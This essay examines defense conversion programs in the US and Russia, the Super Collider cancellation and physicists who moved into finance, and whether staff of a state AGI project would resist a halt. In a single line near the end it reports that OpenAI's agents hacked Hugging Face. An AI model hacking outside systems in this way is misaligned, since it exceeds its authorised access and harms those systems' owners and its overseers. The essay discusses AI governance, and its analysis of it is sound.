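The managers of South Africa's nuclear weapons plant hoped that commercial products would save its jobs, but the plant closed. In the 1990s the United States and Russia tried something similar, called conversion, with far larger workforces. Conversion can mean getting a defense plant to make products civilians will buy, getting its workers into other jobs, or giving a town built around one military employer a new economy.

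A defense plant moving to civilian work needs a product, customers, and a way to make the product at a price they will pay. It usually fails to find customers and to keep the price down, because defense contractors are used to a single customer that tells them what to build and pays extra for performance. Grumman, which made fighters for the US Navy, bought a bus company in 1978, and New York City took the company's buses off its streets after their frames cracked.

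A factory in Kazakhstan that had made nuclear-tipped torpedoes did better. The US Defense Department paid a New York company $3 million to convert it, according to Turpen (2007). The factory went on to make cryogenic vessels, which hold very cold liquids, and kept most of its workers. The region's fast-growing oil and gas industry needed the vessels.

Workers need job openings they can reach and employers willing to hire them. The 1971 American program for aerospace engineers struggled mainly because jobs were so scarce, and retraining could not create more.

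A town needs new employers, who will want land, transport, credit and, in a closed city, permission to enter. Workers' success can even hurt the town if they leave. When the Snezhinsk experts moved to Moscow, Snezhinsk lost their skills and spending.

### American defense workers in the 1990s

Between 1987 and 1997 the United States lost roughly 2.5 million defense jobs, about 1.5 million of them at contractors and the rest among soldiers and the Pentagon's civilian staff.

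In March 1993 President Clinton announced a conversion plan worth about $20 billion over five years. Its best-known part, the Technology Reinvestment Project, shared the cost of developing technology with both military and civilian uses. The project had about $470 million for its first competition and received more than 2,800 proposals asking for $8.5 billion. Applicants had to pay at least half the cost, which favored healthy companies over plants about to close. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and soon ended the project.

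Programs aimed directly at the workers were smaller. Congress provided $150 million from the defense budget for retraining in 1990 and another $75 million in 1992. The total was about $150 for each contractor job lost, although many people needed no help and others could use the government's ordinary retraining programs.

Military bases were often easier to reuse than factories, because they left behind land, housing and sometimes a runway. The US government closed 97 major bases in four rounds between 1988 and 1995. By the mid-2000s, new employers on the old bases had replaced most of the roughly 130,000 civilian jobs the Pentagon had eliminated there. But the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones, so these figures are a better measure of the towns' recovery than of the workers'.

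RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* (1996) followed California's aerospace workers through state earnings records. On average, those who left the industry did roughly as well as people who left other durable goods manufacturers, but that was a low standard because California was in a deep recession. The records also don't cover people who moved out of state, so an engineer with a good job in Texas looks the same in the data as one who has given up looking for work.

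Powers and Markusen were gloomier in *A Just Transition?* (1999). They found that most displaced defense workers had ended up in jobs that paid less than their old ones and made poor use of their skills, and that a sizable minority had lost half their earnings or more.

These results are compatible. If an aerospace engineer and an engineer from a car-parts factory both lost their jobs and took a 25 percent pay cut, RAND's comparison would show no special penalty for defense work, but the aerospace engineer would still earn a quarter less than before. Age probably mattered too, since older people were less likely to find new jobs in the Labor Department's surveys of displaced workers from all industries.

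### A laboratory, a company and an institute

In 1994 the US Energy Department began the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) program. Like the ISTC, it paid former Soviet weapons experts for civilian research, but it was also supposed to create lasting private jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes how a project worked once the program's usual format was in place.

An American national laboratory proposed and supervised the project. An American company matched the government's contribution in cash or with staff time and equipment. Scientists at a Russian institute did much of the research and received their pay through the ISTC or a similar body. The company also had to join an industry coalition, which checked that each proposal contained at least the outline of a business plan. If the technology worked, sales were supposed to support the scientists after the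 government money ran out.

American companies did put something in. About 75 of them had contributed $38 million over four years, according to Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999). But each project depended on all three partners, and any of them could hold it up:

- One American company went bankrupt during a project on radioactive waste, and finding another took two years.
- A larger firm bought the partner in a project on chemical compounds and lost interest, and the project finished eight years after it began.
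- Russian customs rejected a mislabeled testing device for a low-cost artificial leg, which delayed the work by nearly a year.
- A software project stalled for more than six months because key people at the Russian institute had found better-paid jobs elsewhere.

The last of these delays arguably reflected a success for conversion, since the people had found new jobs without the program's help. This assumes the jobs were civilian, which GAO does not specify.

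By October 2007 the department listed 929 projects, including drafts and inactive ones. In 447 of them, American laboratories worked directly with institutes and no company took part. In another 479, a company shared the cost. Only three were business ventures meant to support themselves, and the last of those ended in 2001. Some of the cost-shared projects also led to sales, so counting only these three understates the successes. Schweitzer similarly complained that foreign-funded projects in general were mostly too close to basic research to interest investors, and that the Russian government did not take over the costs as donors had hoped.

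### Who got the money, and how many jobs appeared

GAO's first review of the program, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), found that only 37 percent of the $63.5 million spent by June 1998 had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of the rest stayed with the Energy Department's own laboratories. Nobody knew how much the scientists received, because the institutes deducted overhead and taxes first. The program had employed weapons experts on research projects, but it had not turned those projects into long-term commercial jobs. GAO also warned that some projects might have unintentionally provided information useful for defense.

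Congress responded by limiting the laboratories to 35 percent of the program's funds. It also barred the department from using the money to supplement the income of scientists who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them.

The 2007 review shows how hard it was to enforce that second rule. By then the department said it had supported more than 16,770 people. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people, and checked what those people had declared about their own backgrounds:

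| Group | People | Share of people | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed weapons experience | 2,981 | 46% | $15.0 million |
| Claimed none | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million |

People who claimed relevant experience received about $5,000 on average, and the others about $2,900. In 58 of the 97 projects, the team did not meet the department's requirement that at least 60 percent of members have relevant experience from before 1991. Staff lists also changed after approval. The department approved 27 participants for a project to discover new bioactive compounds but eventually paid 152.

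The Energy Department replied that the declarations were unreliable. American agencies gave little weight to what institute staff said when asked directly about weapons work, and the department preferred the judgment of laboratory experts who knew the institutes. It said that payment data for all its projects, not just those GAO selected, showed that most participants had weapons experience and that these participants had received most of the money. It also saw nothing wrong with including younger scientists, whom some projects needed in order to succeed.

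Part of this reply is convincing. GAO had not chosen its projects at random, so the 54 percent may not hold for the whole program. Three laboratory officials told the auditors that Russian law forbade asking participants about their backgrounds, and a bomb designer might reasonably leave that part of a form blank. Those who claimed no experience were also paid less on average, which would fit if they were assistants helping the experts.

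But reluctance to talk cannot explain everything. Of the people in the records, 972, or 15 percent, were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. The laboratory experts could also be wrong. One was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms was supporting former bioweapons scientists. In July 2007 the Russian project leader told GAO that his institute had never worked on bioweapons, and the department canceled the project that month.

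The department's other main claim was that IPP had created 2,790 long-term private jobs. It got this figure from a survey that relied on the good faith of companies and institutes. An official at one large American company had estimated his total by dividing what the company spent at the institutes by the average salary of its Russian engineers in Moscow. Three of the largest claims looked doubtful when the auditors asked about them:

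| Work | Jobs reported | What GAO heard |
|---|---|---|
| Thorium reactor fuel | 510 | Another Energy Department contract had paid for over 400; no more than 12 people remained |
| Medical and other radioisotopes | 350 | No more than 160 at the institute visited, mostly part-time |
| Two projects with one American company | 250 | At the institute visited for one of them, production had not begun |

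The department disputed the second of these. It said that GAO had declined the institute's offer of further documents, including some on jobs at partner institutes, and that the department had since confirmed the original number. The thorium jobs had existed, but they were temporary and the government was paying for most of them. Across the whole program, 898 of the 2,790 jobs were part-time.

The department argued that any steady civilian work counted as a success. As with the ISTC's part-time grants, that is reasonable if the aim is to stop experts from selling secrets, but not if it is to move them out of weapons work. The department said that only one of the institutes the auditors visited still did weapons work. Whichever the aim, the number of lasting jobs was almost certainly below 2,790, while the department's own target was 11,000 by 2019.

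### Ten cities and 370 jobs

In September 1998 the United States and Russia agreed on the Nuclear Cities Initiative, a program for the closed cities. Russian officials said the ten cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years as the weapons complex shrank. The program started in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk, and the Energy Department thought it might spend $600 million over five years.

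By December 2000 the Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million, about 70 percent of it in the United States, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). Its 26 projects employed about 370 people, most of them part-time, at roughly $43,000 per job, including start-up costs. Total spending was barely 1 percent of the lower estimate of what the cities needed. Russian officials told the auditors that most of the scientists still worked on weapons and drew a state salary for it.

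About 40 percent of the work came from the Open Computing Center in Sarov. The center opened in 1999, partly to resolve a dispute over 16 fast computers that an American company had illegally sold to Russia. Russia agreed to move them out of the weapons institute, and the United States agreed to support the center. Its programmers mainly did contract research for Los Alamos, but a bank had hired them to develop software on a trial basis, and in March 2001 an American engineering company signed a commercial contract. Programming suited a closed city because customers didn't need to enter it.

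The most ambitious project was at Avangard, a plant in Sarov that assembled and dismantled nuclear weapons. The program helped turn some of the plant's buildings into commercial space, where a Western company planned to make supplies for kidney dialysis. Avangard had already manufactured dialysis machines for several years, so its staff had relevant skills. In 2001, before production had begun, the company expected to employ about 150 weapons assembly workers full-time and perhaps 1,000 people eventually.

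About half of the projects paid for things such as medical equipment and school exchanges and were not meant to create jobs for weapons experts. The department said these projects would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the industry officials GAO interviewed said such improvements would make them more likely to invest. A company deciding whether to build in Sarov would presumably care more about whether its managers and customers could enter the city.

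The program ended in September 2006, after the two governments let the agreement behind it expire. Russia's own efforts had also fallen short. In 1998 its government promised $500 million for conversion and another $500 million for restructuring the weapons complex, but eventually delivered less than $200 million.

Weiner concludes that few of the American attempts at job creation or conversion succeeded. Turpen, who worked on these programs at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thought they could have done better. She argues that officials neglected commercial jobs and should have given industry stronger incentives to take part. The torpedo factory is her best evidence, but it is only one case, and she describes the few successes like it as accidents.

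### Planned conversion or general growth

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, spent decades arguing that conversion failed because companies and governments started it too late. He wanted every large defense plant to have a committee of managers and workers to plan civilian products while military orders were still coming in. He also wanted to retrain defense engineers and managers, who in his view had learned to pursue performance with too little regard for cost. Supporters in Congress introduced bills along these lines from the 1960s onward, but Congress never required such committees.

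Many economists thought this was the wrong approach. Murray Weidenbaum, a former Boeing economist who later advised President Reagan, pointed to defense companies' poor record in civilian markets. On this view, a committee at a missile plant has no special insight into what consumers want, and money spent keeping the plant open could do more good elsewhere. The government should instead keep the whole economy growing, help people move to new jobs, and let the plant close if nobody wants it.

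The American experience partly supports each side. The economy grew strongly in the later 1990s and absorbed most displaced workers without anything like Melman's plan. But if Powers and Markusen are right, many of those workers never recovered their old pay. A planning committee might not have restored it either. Hardly any plants tried one, and Grumman failed despite having a civilian product.

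Russia's recovery is better evidence for the economists. Its economy grew by about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006. Officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said they were now paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of their scientists moving to countries of concern. Many institutes had also found commercial customers on their own. The recovery probably did more for the experts than IPP's 2,790 jobs. But much of the new money came from the Russian state, so it often kept experts at their old institutes rather than moving them into the civilian economy. Economic growth can therefore remove scientists' reason to sell secrets and still leave most of the weapons workforce in place.

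### Whether conversion made cuts easier to accept

Advocates of planned conversion also hoped that workers with civilian work lined up, and their representatives in Congress, would resist cuts less.

The American programs did not achieve this where it mattered most. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush tried to end the Seawolf submarine program after the first boat. Connecticut's members of Congress fought to save it, because the shipyard at Groton had little other work. The Navy eventually got three boats. One official reason for the third was to keep submarine builders together until the next design was ready, so it was in effect a follow-on program. Retraining money came to about $150 per lost job, which was never likely to compete with a submarine contract.

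Base closures went through more easily, probably mostly because of Congress's voting rules. An independent commission chose a single list of bases, and Congress could reject the list only as a whole. A member trying to save one base therefore had to win over a majority whose own bases were mostly safe. Aid for reusing the bases may have eased local anger, but its effect is hard to judge because the rules already left opponents with little power.

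In Russia, thousands of weapons workers went on strike in the 1990s, and some scientists traveled to Moscow to protest. According to Weiner, the strikers wanted back wages and higher pay. These protests are poor evidence of resistance to disarmament, since the government could have met the demands without building any warheads. The Nuclear Cities Initiative did not really test whether new jobs would reduce resistance either, because most of the people it paid had kept their weapons jobs.

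The Energy Department defended IPP much as weapons laboratories had defended testing. By 2007 a senior Russian nuclear official said the program was no longer relevant, and 5 of the 14 American companies GAO interviewed agreed with respect to Russia. The State Department had judged that some institutes no longer needed its aid, but the Energy Department was still running 35 projects at 17 of them. The Energy Department had no plan for ending the program and rejected GAO's call to reassess whether it was still needed, saying it had already done so.

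The department also extended IPP to Iraq and Libya in 2004, and later began developing projects to support an American plan for expanding civilian nuclear power. A senior department official told GAO that the department expanded IPP to keep the program relevant. Up to May 2007, 97 percent of the money spent on the Libyan projects went to management and oversight at the department's laboratories.

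## The cancelled Super Collider and the physicists who went into finance

The Energy Department's conversion programs tried to find employers for weapons experts who had few. Some American physicists found work more easily in the same years, without government help, because banks and investment firms wanted to hire them. The usual example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress canceled in October 1993. Some of its physicists went to Wall Street, rather than all of them as the story is usually told, but most of the physicists who entered finance in those years had probably never worked on the collider.

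### What Congress canceled

The collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas, and smashed them together so that physicists could study the resulting particles. Its planned collision energy was nearly three times that of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the European machine later used to discover the Higgs boson, according to *Tunnel Visions*, a history of the project by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb. The collider was meant for pure science, so its staff were not weapons experts, but they had very specialized skills and few other places to use them.

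The Super Collider's estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. By then the federal government and Texas had together spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug about 15 miles of tunnel. Robinson (2015), in *The great high-energy write-off*, also counts 10,000 person-years of work as lost.

The laboratory employed about 2,100 people, but only 190 were physicists with PhDs. According to *A bridge too far* (Riordan 2016), many of the engineers had come from the defense industry, which was shrinking as the Cold War ended. Their move to civilian work at the collider had been a success until it closed.

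### Why the jobs did not save it

In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with building the collider. In 1993 it voted 282 to 143 to reject a bill that would have fully funded it, according to The Scientist. Rising costs, critical audits and the lack of foreign money explain much of the change. But Congress funded the space station that year despite similar problems. *Looking Back* (1993), a summary by the American Institute of Physics, points to the number and location of jobs as a reason for the difference. A collider spokesman said the project was big enough to be visible but, unlike the station, did not employ enough people around the country to outweigh the case for ending it.

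The laboratory had tried to spread the benefits. It boasted of 20,000 orders worth nearly $800 million in 46 states, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). The orders averaged about $40,000, too little for most legislators to care about. Twenty-five states had competed to host the collider, and after Texas won, some governors and members of Congress from the losing states turned against it.

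Texas could not save the project alone, partly because it had lost its most powerful politicians. Jim Wright had left the House, Lloyd Bentsen had left the Senate, and George H. W. Bush had lost the presidency. Of the 113 first-term House members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, and many of them had promised to cut spending. President Clinton sent letters supporting it but did not telephone undecided members. Nixon had approved the Space Shuttle when an election was coming and aerospace workers were unemployed in states he needed. By contrast, AIP noted that nobody saw the collider's end as a defeat for Clinton.

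The physicists were also divided. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate at the University of Texas, visited dozens of legislators, but Senator Bennett Johnston, the project's main defender, was reportedly disappointed that many of Weinberg's colleagues did not join the effort to save it. Other physicists opposed the collider because they feared for their own fields' budgets. Many who had worked on it were employed by universities or other laboratories and would keep their jobs without it, which may have weakened resistance to cancelling it.

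In *Good-bye to the SSC*, the historian Kevles traces physicists' postwar influence largely to the link between physics and national security. After the Cold War, the collider's supporters, like NASA after the Moon landing, could not argue that closing their project would endanger the country.

### About $30,000 each

Congress provided $640 million for an orderly shutdown. The law allowed up to 90 days' termination pay plus reasonable relocation expenses, according to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). The Energy Department settled on 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued life and health insurance. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) put the cost at $78 million for 2,595 people, including workers at three contractors' magnet plants, or about $30,000 each. The department expected to spend more than twice as much closing out subcontracts.

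These terms were much better than South Africa's, where a weapons engineer with average service received at most 14 weeks' pay on leaving. The laboratory's spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that it also planned to spend money on job placement (*Picking Up the Pieces Of the Super Collider*). Neither GAO nor Physics Today reported how many people found jobs this way.

Nearly 2,000 people received termination notices between Thanksgiving and Christmas. A National Research Council committee urged Texas to keep perhaps 100 of the scientists and engineers who knew most about the magnets and computers, because the equipment would be of little use without them. This would cost $20 million to $30 million a year, and the committee warned that Texas had only a few months to act.

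No follow-on program appeared. The most promising plan was a cancer treatment center, with $65 million of the shutdown money set aside for it, but in May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay its running costs. The last of the 190 physicists left for a new job in mid-June, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995). About $2 million worth of property, mostly furniture, office equipment and portable buildings, went to a Texas education program.

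### Where the physicists went

In October 1994 *Science* magazine estimated that about half of the collider's physicists had found work outside physics, as Physics Today reported the following year. This is the best overall figure, though a rough one. Half of the 190 physicists would be about 95 people, across all jobs outside physics. There is no comparable figure for finance alone, or for what became of the engineers and technicians.

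Other laboratories could not hire everyone. John Peoples ran the shutdown in Texas as well as Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory near Chicago. He said he would hire 18 of the collider's 150 high-energy physicists. National laboratories expected only about 160 openings for PhD physicists in all fields in 1995, according to figures from the American Physical Society (APS).

Physics Today described four people from the project:

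- Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.
- George Yost, who had helped lead one of the detector projects, taught himself a programming language and was looking for contract work.
- John McGill, an accelerator physicist, was shutting down the laboratory's computers and still hoped to do research.
- Jim Dunlea, a University of Rochester researcher who had worked on a detector, was at Fidelity Investments in Boston.

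Only Dunlea fits the story of physicists leaving for Wall Street, and he got to Fidelity through a consulting firm that helped companies use new information systems. It helped that the firm's president had been a physicist, because Dunlea had struggled to make employers understand his skills.

About two dozen Russian physicists who had moved to Texas faced the worst prospects, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future*. If they went home, they would face unpaid wages and shrinking institutes, problems the ISTC was about to start relieving.

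### The Wall Street story

*The Legacy of the Super Collider* (Blyth, 2013) gives a first-hand account. Stephen Blyth, a statistician, shared a house at Harvard with two doctoral students in theoretical physics. When the collider was cancelled, they saw the academic job market collapsing and joined a large New York investment bank, and their enthusiasm helped persuade him to follow. He calls this cohort the "SSC generation". Because his housemates were still students, they lost the prospect of an academic career rather than a job, and they would not appear among the 190 physicists who lost jobs in Texas.

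That prospect had been poor for some time. Kirby and Czujko (1993), in *The Physics Job Market*, counted about 800 physics jobs open to PhD physicists in 1992. At least 1,150 new PhDs entered the American market that year, and more than 2,200 people already held temporary research posts. If all 190 collider physicists had started looking at once, they would have increased one year's new entrants by only about a sixth.

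Physicists had also been leaving the field for decades:

| Year | Share of physics PhDs working outside physics |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 32% |
| 1977 | 40% |
| 1981 | 40% |
| 1985 | 41% |
| 1989 | 43% |

Most of the increase came before 1977, long before anyone proposed the collider. These figures cover all work outside physics, including engineering and computing, so they cannot show how many people went into finance. But some physicists had gone into finance before the cancellation. Emanuel Derman, a particle physicist who became one of the best-known financial modelers, joined Goldman Sachs in 1985. *Initial Employment of Physics Doctorate Recipients* (Ellis, 1993) mentions a few theorists expert in the mathematics of chaotic systems who had joined investment companies to try economic forecasting.

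In February 1994 The Harvard Crimson reported that many recent physics PhDs had been forced to take jobs on Wall Street. This was only four months after the vote to cancel the collider, so at least some of the move to finance must have begun earlier. The cancellation probably sped it up by convincing students that things would not improve.

### Why a bank would hire a particle physicist

In the early 1990s, banks were selling more and more derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an exchange rate. For example, a bank might sell a customer the right to buy a share for $100 in a year's time. If the share is then worth $120, the customer gains $20. If it is worth less than $100, the customer doesn't use the right and gains nothing.

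To price the contract, the bank can simulate many possible years on a computer. If there were only four equally likely results, with the share ending at $80, $95, $105 or $120, the customer would gain $0, $0, $5 or $20, an average of $6.25. Ignoring interest, the bank should charge roughly that much to break even. A real calculation uses thousands of simulated years and a more careful model of how prices move.

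Particle physicists already simulated huge numbers of random collisions to predict what a detector should record, then used statistics to pick out a rare signal from the noise. They could write the programs themselves. Some of the equations for derivative prices also closely resemble those for the spread of heat.

Banks had no use for the physicists' other knowledge, such as how to steer a proton beam or keep a superconducting magnet cold. Employers outside finance also wanted only some of their skills. The companies that called McGill, for example, wanted him for what he had learned about computer networks.

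Money mattered too. American citizens who earned physics doctorates in 1992 had a median salary of $32,000 in temporary research posts and $46,000 in permanent jobs of all kinds, according to Ellis.

### General and specialized skill

Many employers can use a general skill, such as programming, while only a few can use a specialized one, such as winding superconducting magnets. Most experts have some of each, and the mix affects how much a closure hurts them and who will want to hire them next.

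Suppose a theorist and a magnet technician each earn $45,000 at the collider (all salaries here are invented). A bank offers the theorist $70,000 for her mathematics and programming. The technician's best offer nearby is $25,000, because hardly anyone else needs magnet skills. If a foreign laboratory offers each of them $50,000 to help build a similar machine, only the technician would earn more there than at home.

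The bank has removed the theorist's hardship without spreading her specialized knowledge. A job at a bank would make a former weapons expert less willing to sell weapons knowledge and less likely to meet a buyer, whereas a job with a foreign arms maker would only make the expert less willing to sell. AI researchers may be a harder case, since many of the companies trying to hire them want their specialized knowledge.

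Rich employers choose the people with the most general skill, so a hiring boom in finance may leave behind the technicians with the most specialized knowledge. If Schweitzer was right that states seeking weapons mainly wanted people to fill in technical details, those left behind could include some of the experts such states most wanted to recruit.

The Super Collider's cancellation supports only half of this argument. Its physicists found other work, but their specialty was not dangerous and they had published much of it, so nobody was trying to keep it from spreading. Some staff hoped to make magnets for the Large Hadron Collider.

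The dispersal was a serious loss for American particle physics. The project was supposed to create more than 2,000 high-tech jobs, and people had given up secure posts to join it. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Jim Siegrist had left a professorship at Berkeley two years earlier and moved his family to Texas. The teams that had learned to build the magnets broke up, and leadership of the field passed to Europe. A government that wants to end a dangerous program might welcome that kind of loss, because it makes the program harder to restart.

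Many physicists who left the field did well. In a later AIP survey of physicists in the private sector, 71 percent called their new careers intellectually challenging, according to Pacific Standard's *Life After Academia*. The survey was not about collider staff in particular, and people with disappointing careers may have been less likely to answer.

### Did the physicists make finance more dangerous?

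Moving experts into a new industry could shift the danger there instead of removing it. Blyth argues that by 2008 many financial engineers had a "quant delusion", an excessive faith in mathematical models. He wonders whether the collider vote contributed to that year's financial crisis, but concedes that a direct causal link is hard to prove.

Banks had a real modeling problem, because they had sold securities that were safe only if large numbers of mortgages did not default together, and they had little data on how often that would happen. Suppose two mortgages each have a 5 percent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both is 0.25 percent. If a fall in house prices would make both borrowers default, it could be as high as 5 percent, or twenty times greater. A physicist might be especially prone to misjudging this risk, because house buyers, unlike protons, change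 their behavior when people bet on them.

The collider's closure can have contributed very little to the 2008 financial crisis. Even if all of the roughly 95 people who left physics had gone to banks, they would have been a tiny part of the industry. New physics PhDs already outnumbered openings in physics by at least 350 a year, so banks could have hired plenty of physicists anyway. Overconfidence in models also didn't require physicists. David Li, who introduced the best-known formula for linked defaults, had trained in actuarial science and statistics. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after trusting its models too much, had two Nobel-winning economists among its partners. Reckless lending and heavy borrowing also caused much of the damage in 2008, and the people who built the models usually controlled neither.

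Blyth's more general worry is harder to dismiss. Financial firms paid people for immediate profits and left others with much of the loss if a model later failed, so more skilled modelers could help banks take larger risks. That danger came from how the industry was run and would have existed whether the new recruits had trained in physics, statistics or economics.

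## Would the staff of a state AGI project resist a halt?

The Super Collider's staff stood to lose their jobs and knew it, but they had too little influence in Congress to save the project. The directors of the American weapons laboratories had far more influence, and they used it against test bans. People who expect the staff of a state AGI project to resist a halt are assuming that they would behave like the directors. That argument has four premises:

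- A halt would cost the staff income, status or a purpose they care about.
- They would realize this in time to act.
- They could influence the decision.
- They would use their influence against the halt.

All four have to be true. For AI staff, the most doubtful points are how much they would lose from a halt and which side they would take.

### What private AI staff would lose

Private AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity normally vests over several years, and employees who leave before then lose the part they have not yet earned. Its value depends on what investors expect the company to earn, so it gives staff a direct stake in continued progress.

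The sums are very large. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has also ended a six-month wait before a new employee's equity starts to vest, Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants* reported. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have let staff turn some of their shares into cash:

| Employee share sale | Total |
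|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about $7 billion |

The OpenAI totals for 2024 and 2026 come from Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*. In the October 2025 sale, more than 600 current and former employees received an average of about $11 million, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

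Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. In June, outstanding options to buy its shares at a fixed price were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise, and holders could already exercise options accounting for about half of that amount. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that eligible staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after the company published its 2026 results. So at the end of November, most of their wealth in the company was still exposed to a fall in the share price.

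Suppose an engineer has 100,000 options, half of them vested, at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.89. If the shares trade at $74, her options are worth $7.1 million. The government then bans the training of new models, the share price halves to $37, and the company dismisses her. She loses the unvested options, and the rest are worth $1.7 million. If the company had kept her on, her options would be worth $3.4 million. The fall in price therefore costs her $3.7 million, and the dismissal a further $1.7 million.

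It is hard to say how far the shares would fall. Companies would continue to sell their existing models, and a ban on all of them would protect each one from a rival's better model. But investors have paid for growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its core plan is to automate AI research, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A ban on that research would probably hurt the share price badly.

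Recent recruits, who have little vested stock and have sold none, have more financial reason to fear a halt than employees who have already sold shares worth $11 million.

### What a salary would change

A state project would probably pay salaries. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, but the project could pay more by employing people through contractors, as the weapons laboratories do. It could also offer job security, a security clearance, unusually powerful computers and the sense of serving the country. None of these becomes more valuable when the project makes faster progress, so its staff would lack the financial reason to hurry that private employees have.

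Some researchers might gain from closure. Someone earning $190,000 from the government could go back to a private company for several times as much, as long as private companies were still allowed to do the work. A halt that covered every company would do the most to stop dangerous research, but it would also remove that option and so cost the state's researchers the most.

Researchers who came from private companies might also still own shares in them. Those shares could rise if the government closed only its own project, and would probably fall if it halted the companies' projects too. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars government employees from decisions that affect their own investments, but it might not cover contractors' staff.

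Technicians, guards and administrators would have no offers from AI companies, and if the project were at a remote site, they might have to move to find any similar job.

Staff would lose more than money in a halt, as many of South Africa's nuclear weapons staff did when their program ended. People who joined a state AGI project to keep their country ahead of China might find a halt harder to accept, especially if they doubted that China would stop too.

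### What the staff would know and what they could do

Technical staff would often see a halt coming because they would be the first to get alarming test results. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, and also whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount or a model shows an ability on an agreed list. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the level of danger that requires a pause.

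This would give leaders early warning, but it would also make them depend on the staff's tests. A team that wanted to continue could choose easier tests or describe a bad result as a minor fault. The team might do so without being dishonest, since people who have spent years on a system may sincerely think they understand it. The weapons laboratories had the same influence over leaders when they judged whether warheads were reliable.

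Staff might resist a halt less if leaders called it temporary, because those who expect to resume work have little reason to oppose it. But if leaders kept extending the halt, staff would eventually stop believing them.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a channel for dissent, in which a representative would speak for a worried employee so that the employee could stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. She designed it for safety concerns, but it would be sensible to offer the same kind of hearing to an engineer who thought a halt was a mistake, since he might otherwise appeal privately to a sympathetic senator.

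Secrecy would make it difficult for a state project's staff to campaign publicly, as it did in South Africa. Staff at private companies have more freedom, and at Anthropic they also have votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares have no financial value but carry votes on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

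Founders' and employees' shares could matter in a dispute over safety at Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, an independent trust generally has the power to choose a majority of the company's board, and the company warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, they might be able to stop a halt that the trust's directors wanted. A government project would have no such shares.

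### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

AI staff have already overturned one decision by their employer's board. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned that week, and most of the directors left.

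The staff had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned. By August 2026 employees were selling at a valuation of $852 billion, about ten times as high, although each old share had gained less than tenfold because OpenAI had issued new ones.

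The letter is good evidence that AI staff can have a lot of influence, but weak evidence about how they would respond to a safety halt. The board had not ordered one, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The board also explained his removal poorly. Some employees were probably loyal to Altman or reluctant to be the only person on their team who hadn't signed.

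Microsoft's offer of jobs also made the threat credible. Because the staff could continue the same work there, the offer gave them more power to defend their present jobs, although a good outside option usually gives people less reason to do so. If a halt covered Microsoft too, the staff could still resign, but they could not continue the research there.

Some of the people involved later left OpenAI over safety. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter, left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, resigned the same week, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic.

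### The letter of July 2026

Leike also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that employees of AI companies published after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It had 1,171 signatures by 29 July and later passed 1,300. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet.

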